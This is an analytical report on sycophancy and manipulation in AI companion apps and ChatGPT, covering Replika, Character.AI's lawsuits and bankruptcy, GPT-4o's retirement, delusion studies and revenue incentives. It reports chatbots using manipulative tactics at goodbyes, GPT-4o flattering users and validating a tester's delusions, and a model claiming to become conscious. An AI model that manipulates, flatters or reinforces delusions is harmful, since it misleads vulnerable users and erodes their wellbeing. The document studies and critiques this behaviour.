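The apps in the audit do not seem to have been tuned this way. If engagement had closely shaped their goodbyes, the hook should have been the most common tactic, but it appeared in only 16 percent of manipulative replies. Claims of being hurt were more common, although they kept people talking least and were among the most damaging to the company. The companions may have been imitating dramatic fiction or following instructions from the people who wrote the characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. The audit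 shows that the behavior is common, but it does not show that user signals selected it.

### Replika and the removal of erotic role-play

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017 as a single companion that learns about its user. Subscribers could make it a romantic partner, and many used it for erotic role-play. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes an earlier study by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

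On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the app's lack of age checks. Within days, users in other countries also found that their companions turned down sexual advances. The order did not require Luka to end the app's erotic role-play with consenting adults, so it can explain at most part of the change.

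Many users described the change as the loss of a partner. De Freitas and colleagues call their responses "grief-like", and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced a partial reversal. Only people who had joined before February 1, 2023, could return to the earlier version of the app.

Attached users can thus create firm-level pressure too. Luka's users had paid for the feature, talked to reporters, and could cancel. Luka risked its standing with regulators if it kept the feature and with customers if it removed it. It compromised by keeping the feature for users already attached to it and withholding it from new ones. OpenAI faced similar protests when it withdrew GPT-4o in 2025.

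The regulator's case took much longer. In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros, mainly because it lacked a valid legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and failed to verify ages. The Garante announced the fine in May, more than two years after the original order, and opened another inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka had meanwhile made many changes to the app, and Harvard Gazette reported in September 2025 that Replika still had millions of active users.

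Replika still tried to keep users in conversation after this. In the audit of goodbyes, it answered 31 percent of them manipulatively. The audit relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so its results date from at least 15 months after the Italian order. But the Garante had never ruled on goodbyes, and telling a company to check ages and justify its use of data gives it no particular reason to change how its app responds to them.

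### Character.AI and the lawsuits over teenage users

Character.AI lets users talk with chatbots that speak as fictional or real people, and create their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), founded the company in 2021. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. The next year, Google licensed its technology and rehired both founders.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The suit alleged that the company had not taken proper measures to prevent an inappropriate relationship between the boy and a chatbot, or responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen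 mental health harms*). Other families later sued over suicides, self-harm and sexual content. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Character.AI added safety features for teenagers, including a separate version of its product and a way for parents to see some of their children's activity. It announced its largest change on October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued. Users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and could use tools for making videos and stories instead. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. It said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI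 and six other companies to explain how they protect minors. Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

With so many pressures at once, it is impossible to say which of them decided the matter. Together they produced a change that conversation-level signals would have counted against, since teenagers who talk for hours score highly on any measure of engagement. But the change came roughly 20 months after Setzer's death, whereas OpenAI reversed its flattering update in days.

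In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) quotes a filing in which the parties asked the Florida court to pause the case while they wrote up the agreement. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the payments with what the company earned from teenage users. The settlements meant no jury would decide whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

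They did not end the company's legal troubles either. Kentucky's attorney general sued the same month, alleging that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm". Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

### Two hours a day and a loss every month

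Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. A sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, shows that people used the app heavily but that this use brought in little money.

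*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 12 million people used Character.AI each month and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. The declaration does not specify whether these figures predate or follow the removal of open-ended chat for minors, so they cannot show how many users Character.AI lost because of the restriction.

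Revenue, however, kept growing. Monthly subscription income rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising brought in $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, and $2.5 million in August 2026, when total revenue was $5.3 million. Restricting minors may have slowed this growth but did not reverse it.

Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* reports that Character.AI spent about $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or $7 million a month. With 12 million monthly users, that is about 58 cents per user each month, compared with 44 cents of revenue per user in August. The company was therefore losing money on the average user even before paying staff or lawyers. Its operating losses were $8 million to $9 million a month, so it would have needed about two and a half times its August revenue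 to break even.

Long conversations added directly to these losses, independently of reputation, because every message uses computing power whether or not the user pays. A social network can let people scroll for two hours cheaply, but a chatbot has to generate each reply. Engagement is worth having for a companion app only if subscriptions and advertising bring in more than the computing costs, and at Character.AI they did not.

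In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the filings describe enormous legal costs but also a business that would have been unsustainable even without them, so it would be wrong to treat the bankruptcy as a punishment for how the chatbots behaved.

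The legal trouble may have hurt Character.AI more by driving away investors than through legal bills. A startup that loses $8 million a month can survive for years if investors keep funding it, as they have at many AI companies. By Rijo's account, the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. Customers don't appear to have left in large numbers over the deaths, since subscription and advertising income were both still rising. A profitable companion app would be less exposed to pressure from investors.

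### What the buyers took

In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission. At the start of Character.AI's bankruptcy, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property but did not offer to run the app. Disney also hired several of the company's technical staff and made Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former chief executive, Disney's chief technology officer, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The app could have shut down if no other buyer had come forward.

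On December 2, 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, the bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the buyer is a new company backed by a venture fund called Octave. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of the company.

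The buyer's contract covers the models and their parameters, the characters, training data, usage records and users' conversations, as Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reported before the auction. Character.AI has since said that it will not transfer any accounts or data of users under 18. State attorneys general still objected to the sale of user data. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that on December 3 they and the court's consumer privacy monitor asked for a week's delay of the hearing, which the judge had scheduled for December 7 and 8. Neither sale can close without court approval.

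If the sale goes through, the company will have failed, but the replicators, which are the weights and data that produce its chatbots' behavior, will pass to a new owner largely intact. Lewontin expected fleas to stop the myxoma virus from becoming milder because they could spread it from dead rabbits, and a bankruptcy sale similarly passes on weights and data from a failed company. Such a sale also usually frees the buyer from most of the seller's debts and legal claims, so the new owner need not bear the costs of the earlier behavior.

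### Larger companies and the companion market

Large companies have also built companions. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to the app for its chatbot Grok. The best known, an anime-style woman called Ani, had instructions to act as a jealous girlfriend, and talking to her could raise an affection score that unlocked more revealing clothes. Child-safety groups objected, and xAI was among the seven companies that received the Federal Trade Commission's orders that September, but it kept Ani and soon added a male character. Meta, which had put AI characters on Instagram and its other services, was strongly criticized in August 2025 after reporters revealed internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. General-purpose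 chatbots can become companions too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that over a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed signs of strong emotional attachment to it.

### Did the costs change the behavior or move it?

The clearest effect of the lawsuits and investigations was to restrict the behavior to adults. Character.AI and Meta both kept their companions but closed them to minors, at least for open-ended conversation. This protects some of the people most at risk, provided that age checks work. Adults can also form painful attachments, as Replika's users showed in 2023, but their complaints have mostly been about losing a companion, which pushes companies to preserve attachment.

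Scrutiny may also have made companies less manipulative toward the users they kept. In the audit of goodbyes, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, which had all faced public controversy or legal trouble, gave manipulative replies to a smaller share of goodbyes than PolyBuzz and Talkie did. But five apps are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody measured the same apps before their troubles began. The difference could just as well come from the kinds of characters each app promotes. Even Chai, the least manipulative of the five, gave such replies to more than one goodbye in eight, though a companion app can operate without them, as Flourish did.

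Some evidence suggests that companion apps end up with companies that have less to lose. Google and Disney each took Character.AI's technology and some of its people, but left the app to others. A company that sells films and theme park tickets to families has good reason not to own a chatbot that state attorneys general accuse of harming children, while a newly formed company has no such business to protect. But xAI and Meta both had a great deal to lose and entered the market anyway. A company's products and customers seem to matter more than its size.

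Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. It would take over the app without the teenagers' accounts. The app spent more on computing than it earned, so Smirks and Pangs would have to make replies cheaper or earn more from the remaining adults through subscriptions and advertising.

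## The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Unlike Character.AI and Replika, which sold attachment, OpenAI sold a general-purpose assistant. It learned how strongly some users felt about GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the protests that followed, reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within days of the removal, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

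OpenAI had described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and many users found it cold. Low quotes one user who told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said users' passion for one model or the other "recalibrated me a bit". Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to particular models for about a year, so the company knew about the attachment but seems to have underestimated what attached users would do.

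### How a model gained defenders

Public opinion pushed OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, then to bring GPT-4o back in August. Both were firm-level pressures, but they worked in opposite directions because different people were complaining. Many of the April complaints came from people who had seen screenshots of absurd praise, while the August complaints came from people who had used the model for months and lost it.

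OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between replies, which made its manner more appealing. Some users became attached to that manner and, like Replika's subscribers in 2023, protested when they lost it. A behavior that had spread because users liked it in conversations thus gained supporters who could make it harder to remove. This could happen without any planning by the model or the company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

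These defenders are better placed to complain than the people who benefit from a model's removal. Users who lose a favorite model know it the same day, while someone who avoided a delusion because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o never finds out and has no reason to write to the company. Someone already in such a delusion may trust the chatbot too much to complain about it. Families of such users did complain, but later and through lawsuits.

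Attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found signs of a personal bond with the chatbot in 402 of them, or 27 percent. Other users had lost a tool they relied on for work, which one called "a huge blow to business", or resented losing the choice of model. In 93 posts, users expressed both practical dependence and a personal bond. The 27 percent may be an underestimate, since people who love a chatbot may find it easier to complain about lost work than to admit the attachment. Still, people with ordinary consumer complaints also joined the protest, and OpenAI could have avoided some of those complaints by giving notice.

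OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored the model because some subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to GPT-5 and some preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI had evidence about attachment five months before the protests, from two studies with the MIT Media Lab. The two organizations summarized both studies in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

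In the first study, OpenAI ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support, and compared the results with surveys of more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. Emotional conversations made up a large share of use only for a small group of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. These people were also more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

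The second study was a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice, and also compared personal conversations with impersonal ones. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. People can apparently depend on a chatbot without treating it as a friend, which fits the #Keep4o posts about work.

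Longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The studies relied partly on self-reports and covered only adults in the United States using English. They had not been peer-reviewed when OpenAI and MIT announced them.

The announcement also warned that platform-wide averages may hide effects on a small group. An A/B test that compares average engagement has the same weakness.

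In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, were strongly attached to ChatGPT. The company was looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so its estimate would leave out many people who were merely fond of GPT-4o.

OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.06 percent, and a classifier catches 80 percent of attached users and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 0.15 percent of users, and two thirds of those flags would be wrong. The real number of attached users could be well below a million, or well above it if the classifier misses many cases.

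### A safer chatbot and a growth target

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI tested a system that could switch individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Turley announced the test in a September 2025 post, which Willison reproduces. The post responded to what Turley called "strong reactions" from users. Subscribers who had just got GPT-4o back might find that another model answered the messages they cared about most.

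On October 3, OpenAI released the version of GPT-5 that did far better on the company's new test of emotional reliance. But on October 14, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman promised a ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, including acting like a friend, though only for users who wanted this. He also said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

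That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange over sycophancy in the spring, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reprinted.

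Turley's remark is the most direct evidence that someone in charge at OpenAI thought restraint had a commercial cost, but it does not establish that he was right. Google had released a popular image generator in August, and its Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI would have worried about growth that autumn even if GPT-5 had flattered people as much as GPT-4o did. The target also did not require more flattery, although users returning daily was one of the measures that had favored the flattering update in April.

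The pressure increased in December, when Altman sent the "code red" memo. According to the Journal, the memo called for better use of user signals, and Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. He also said ChatGPT should focus more on personalization, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) separately confirmed the memo through people familiar with it, and reported that Altman wanted to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

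Letting users choose a friendlier personality spares people who dislike flattery, but those who choose a chatbot that acts like a friend may be the most affected by it. In the MIT trial, participants with a stronger tendency toward attachment, and those who saw the chatbot as a possible friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. The trial did not test whether letting users choose a personality makes this worse.

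### Why the second removal lasted

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, and some tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered much of what its supporters wanted. The company said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

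The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so most of the users counted could not select it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. Subscribers also had to change the default setting to use it. Even so, 2 percent is a small group to justify the cost of maintaining an old model that had become the subject of lawsuits. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement, and nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed to the decision.

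GPT-4o's defenders therefore kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months. Their influence on its successors lasted longer, because OpenAI used what people had liked about GPT-4o to decide how later models should behave. Developers could still use older versions of GPT-4o. The most recent fixed version dates from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, so people who rebuild their companion with it do not get the model they knew in 2025.

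### Evidence that later models are less sycophantic

Whether OpenAI kept the warmth and dropped the sycophancy depends partly on how one measures each. Most of the evidence about everyday flattery comes from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o in its tests. The company also had clinicians compare the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o in 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and they found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating answers about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, so the 42 percent figure is less exact than it looks.

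OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the company changes its tests and graders. OpenAI's later figures therefore cannot simply be added to this trend.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York and King's College London compared how five models responded to a user with delusions. A researcher first played Lee, a withdrawn, depressed man who became convinced over a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT that he was living in a computer simulation. The team then sent each model new messages from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication.

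Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, including accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, including suggesting outside help. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

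GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, GPT-4o reassured him that "The glitches are real". GPT-5.2's safety score rose with the same material. Grok and Gemini were as new as GPT-5.2 but did no better than GPT-4o, so newer models were not automatically safer.

The study also found that GPT-4o expressed the least warmth of the five models. GPT-5.2 was warmer, yet far less willing to accept Lee's delusions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model for warmth can make it less accurate, but these results suggest that a developer can avoid at least the worst of this trade-off.

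However, Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024. OpenAI's 2025 updates made the model more sycophantic and may account for much of users' attachment to it. The version that people protested to keep might have scored worse on risk and higher on warmth. The team also collected only one reply for most combinations of prompt and conversation length. A later study, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), criticizes the small number of models and the loosely controlled script.

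The team made its test from a conversation between Lee and GPT-5 Instant in September 2025. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. A researcher was steering it, and one conversation can't show how often this happens, but the model that users had just called cold could still be led into the behavior that OpenAI wanted to stop. GPT-5.2's good scores are therefore probably due more to OpenAI's work after August than to the original switch from GPT-4o.

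*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found some improvement even in the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the two models, and two research assistants and an AI model graded the results. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Results differed considerably when the researchers used the same models through the API, as Nicholls and colleagues did in their test, so the exact scores from that test may not apply to ChatGPT.

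Results from real conversations are less encouraging. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation called DelusionEval from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones, even when the same company made both. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of relevant cases, up from 30.0 percent.

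GPT-5.2 came out only ten days after the code red memo, too soon to show the effects of a renewed emphasis on user signals. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, is a better test. Digital Trends, summarizing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found the model less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. The summary gives no figures for the improvement. If the finding is right, a company can emphasize user signals again without bringing back GPT-4o's worst behavior, at least while it also trains and tests against that behavior.

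### Did restraint cost OpenAI users?

ChatGPT usage did not collapse when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in early August and 800 million in October. By April 2026, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million.

ChatGPT's growth did slow, though. Weekly users increased by about 50 million a month between March and August 2025, when GPT-4o was the default, and by roughly half that over the following eight months. ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Digital Trends reports that the figure for October 2026 was still "more than 900 million". Competition from Google, or the difficulty of finding new users for a product so many people already have, could explain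 the slowdown as easily as a less flattering model could.

A rising total is weak evidence that reducing sycophancy lost OpenAI no users, because it does not show how many users a more sycophantic ChatGPT would have had. If that version had reached 950 million users while the real one reached 900 million, restraint would have lost OpenAI 50 million users even as the total grew. OpenAI also added features and restored some of GPT-4o's warmth while it was reducing sycophancy.

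Weekly user counts are a poor measure of this loss. A person who used to talk to GPT-4o for three hours a day and now asks GPT-5 for one recipe a week still counts as one weekly user. Even if all 1.2 million users whom OpenAI estimated to be attached had left, the total would have fallen by only 0.15 percent. Daily use, messages per person and cancellations would be better measures. OpenAI has published how much sycophantic responses fell in its early A/B tests of GPT-5, but does not appear to have published how return visits changed in those tests.

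OpenAI has also reported a direct test of a narrower kind of restraint. It compared ChatGPT with and without "safety summaries", which help the chatbot recognize signs of self-harm or violence that emerge over time, and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred in everyday chats. That is plausible, because most people never have a conversation in which the summaries matter. A less agreeable personality, however, changes the chatbot for everyone, and users had called the new personality cold.

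## Business customers, subscriptions and advertising

Users who missed GPT-4o could put pressure on OpenAI partly because many of them paid for subscriptions. Companies that buy AI models for their employees or products can pay far more, and they seem to have less use for flattery. A bank that has a model check its contracts loses money if the model praises a bad clause. If such customers supply most of a developer's income, the argument goes, the developer will train its models to be frank, and ordinary users will benefit too. That would happen only if business buyers notice sycophancy and switch developers because of it, and if the developer then changes the model that ordinary users talk to.

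### What each payer rewards

The manager who pays for a business account may never read the conversations. She judges the model by its results, such as whether the code runs or the invoices add up, so sycophancy affects her decision to keep paying only when it causes an error that somebody finds. Coding errors are relatively easy to find, because automatic tests can expose them within minutes. But if the chatbot praises an employee's weak strategy memo, the strategy may fail a year later without anyone connecting the failure to the chatbot.

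A subscriber both reads the replies and pays for them, usually with a flat monthly fee. The company wants subscribers to renew, and those who like being agreed with may well renew. An advertiser pays for the user's attention, not for the replies, so it usually loses nothing when the user gets bad advice.

How a company charges also determines whether it gains from longer conversations. The table gives a company's monthly profit from one user in a made-up example where each reply costs one cent to generate.

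| Who pays | Price | Profit at 200 replies | Profit at 2,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, by use | 3 cents per reply | $4 | $40 |
| Subscriber | $20 per month | $18 | $0 |
| Advertiser | 1.5 cents per reply | $1 | $10 |

Developers bill businesses by the token, a fragment of text, which rewards length even more than advertising does. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that Anthropic earns more revenue when a task takes more tokens. A coding assistant that goes along with a bad plan and then spends an afternoon repairing the result uses more tokens, and so earns its developer more, than one that objects at the start. But business customers, unlike people using a free chatbot, see a bill they can react to. Some have already pulled back because of usage costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise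 AI*.

When subscribers pay a flat fee, every extra reply reduces the company's profit, so the most profitable subscriber renews every year and sends few messages. This gives the company a reason to avoid teasers and other tricks that prolong conversations, but not to avoid encouraging attachment, which makes people reluctant to cancel.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI get their money

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. On October 26, 2026, it filed a Form S-1, the document American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion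 in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Before the filing became public, Morningstar's analyst estimated that businesses supplied about 80 percent of revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* likewise reports that most revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and that subscriptions such as Pro and Max supply part of the rest.

In August 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses, up from about 40 percent early in the year. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, also reports that consumer revenue grew by 20 percent and business revenue by 32 percent in July alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives total revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter and about 100 million paying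 ChatGPT customers, or 8.5 percent of weekly users. The customer count and percentage imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, well above the "more than 900 million" reported in October.

Revenue is far more concentrated than use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives total revenue for that period as $33 billion, so the five paid an average of about $1.65 billion each, roughly as much as 9 million people paying $20 a month. But a thumbs-up may count the same whoever gives it. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so much of the evidence about which replies people like probably comes from users who bring in money only through advertising.

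### Two positions on advertising

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay ad-free. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, replies influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for.

Anthropic argued that people reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine, often about sensitive matters. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant paid by advertisers has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause, and the user cannot easily tell which shaped the answer. Anthropic added that developers are still learning how the goals they set for a model turn into behavior, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable results. Its argument most relevant to sycophancy was that even ads kept outside the replies would encourage the company to increase how long people spend with Claude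 and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic also expected these incentives to grow once they became part of revenue targets.

The statement suits Anthropic's business, and the company gave up relatively little by making it. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic did not discuss whether subscriptions also reward return visits, and it said it might change its position but promised to be open about its reasons. Its president, Daniela Amodei, took a similar position on attachment in October. *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying that Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner", which is easier to promise when most of a company's revenue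 comes from work.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, that it would bring its $8-a-month Go subscription to the United States and soon begin testing ads. The ads would appear on the free and Go tiers but not on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI said the ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying.

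Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's promises that advertising will never drive ChatGPT's responses, that the company will keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it will never sell users' data to them. CMOtech reports that OpenAI also promised to always offer a way to avoid ads. According to the same report, OpenAI said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

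The pledge about time does not cover how often people return. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo of October 2025 set a target for daily active users, which the company could pursue without making any conversation longer. People who come back every day see more ads, even if each visit is short. The promise to keep advertisers out of the responses doesn't remove the incentive to bring them back, because a reply can flatter a user without mentioning a product.

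In March, OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed the ads. In May, it announced an expansion to five more countries, including Japan and Brazil. Stable trust is mildly reassuring about the ads, but it would not show that sycophancy had not increased, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one.

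OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February over the ads. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, she alleged that the company risked optimizing for engagement as social media companies do. OpenAI has since written, in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, that it will add ad formats and explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Anthropic had predicted this kind of growth, but the growth does not show that ordinary replies have changed. PYMNTS reports that the advertising business's results were still unclear in November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's revenue now depends on attention.

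### Do business buyers leave over flattery?

Business customers move their money between AI suppliers quickly. OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to models from many developers, analyzed about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic had three quarters of these companies' combined spending on the two suppliers at the beginning of 2026, but the split was roughly even by September, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. In terms of the Price equation, billing by use shortens the round of company growth, because a customer can shift its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

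OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credited this shift to the company's coding tools and a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's slower third quarter to the quality of its models relative to its rivals' and to problems with data retention. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as the main difficulties in adopting AI. None of these accounts describes a customer that switched because a model agreed too readily.

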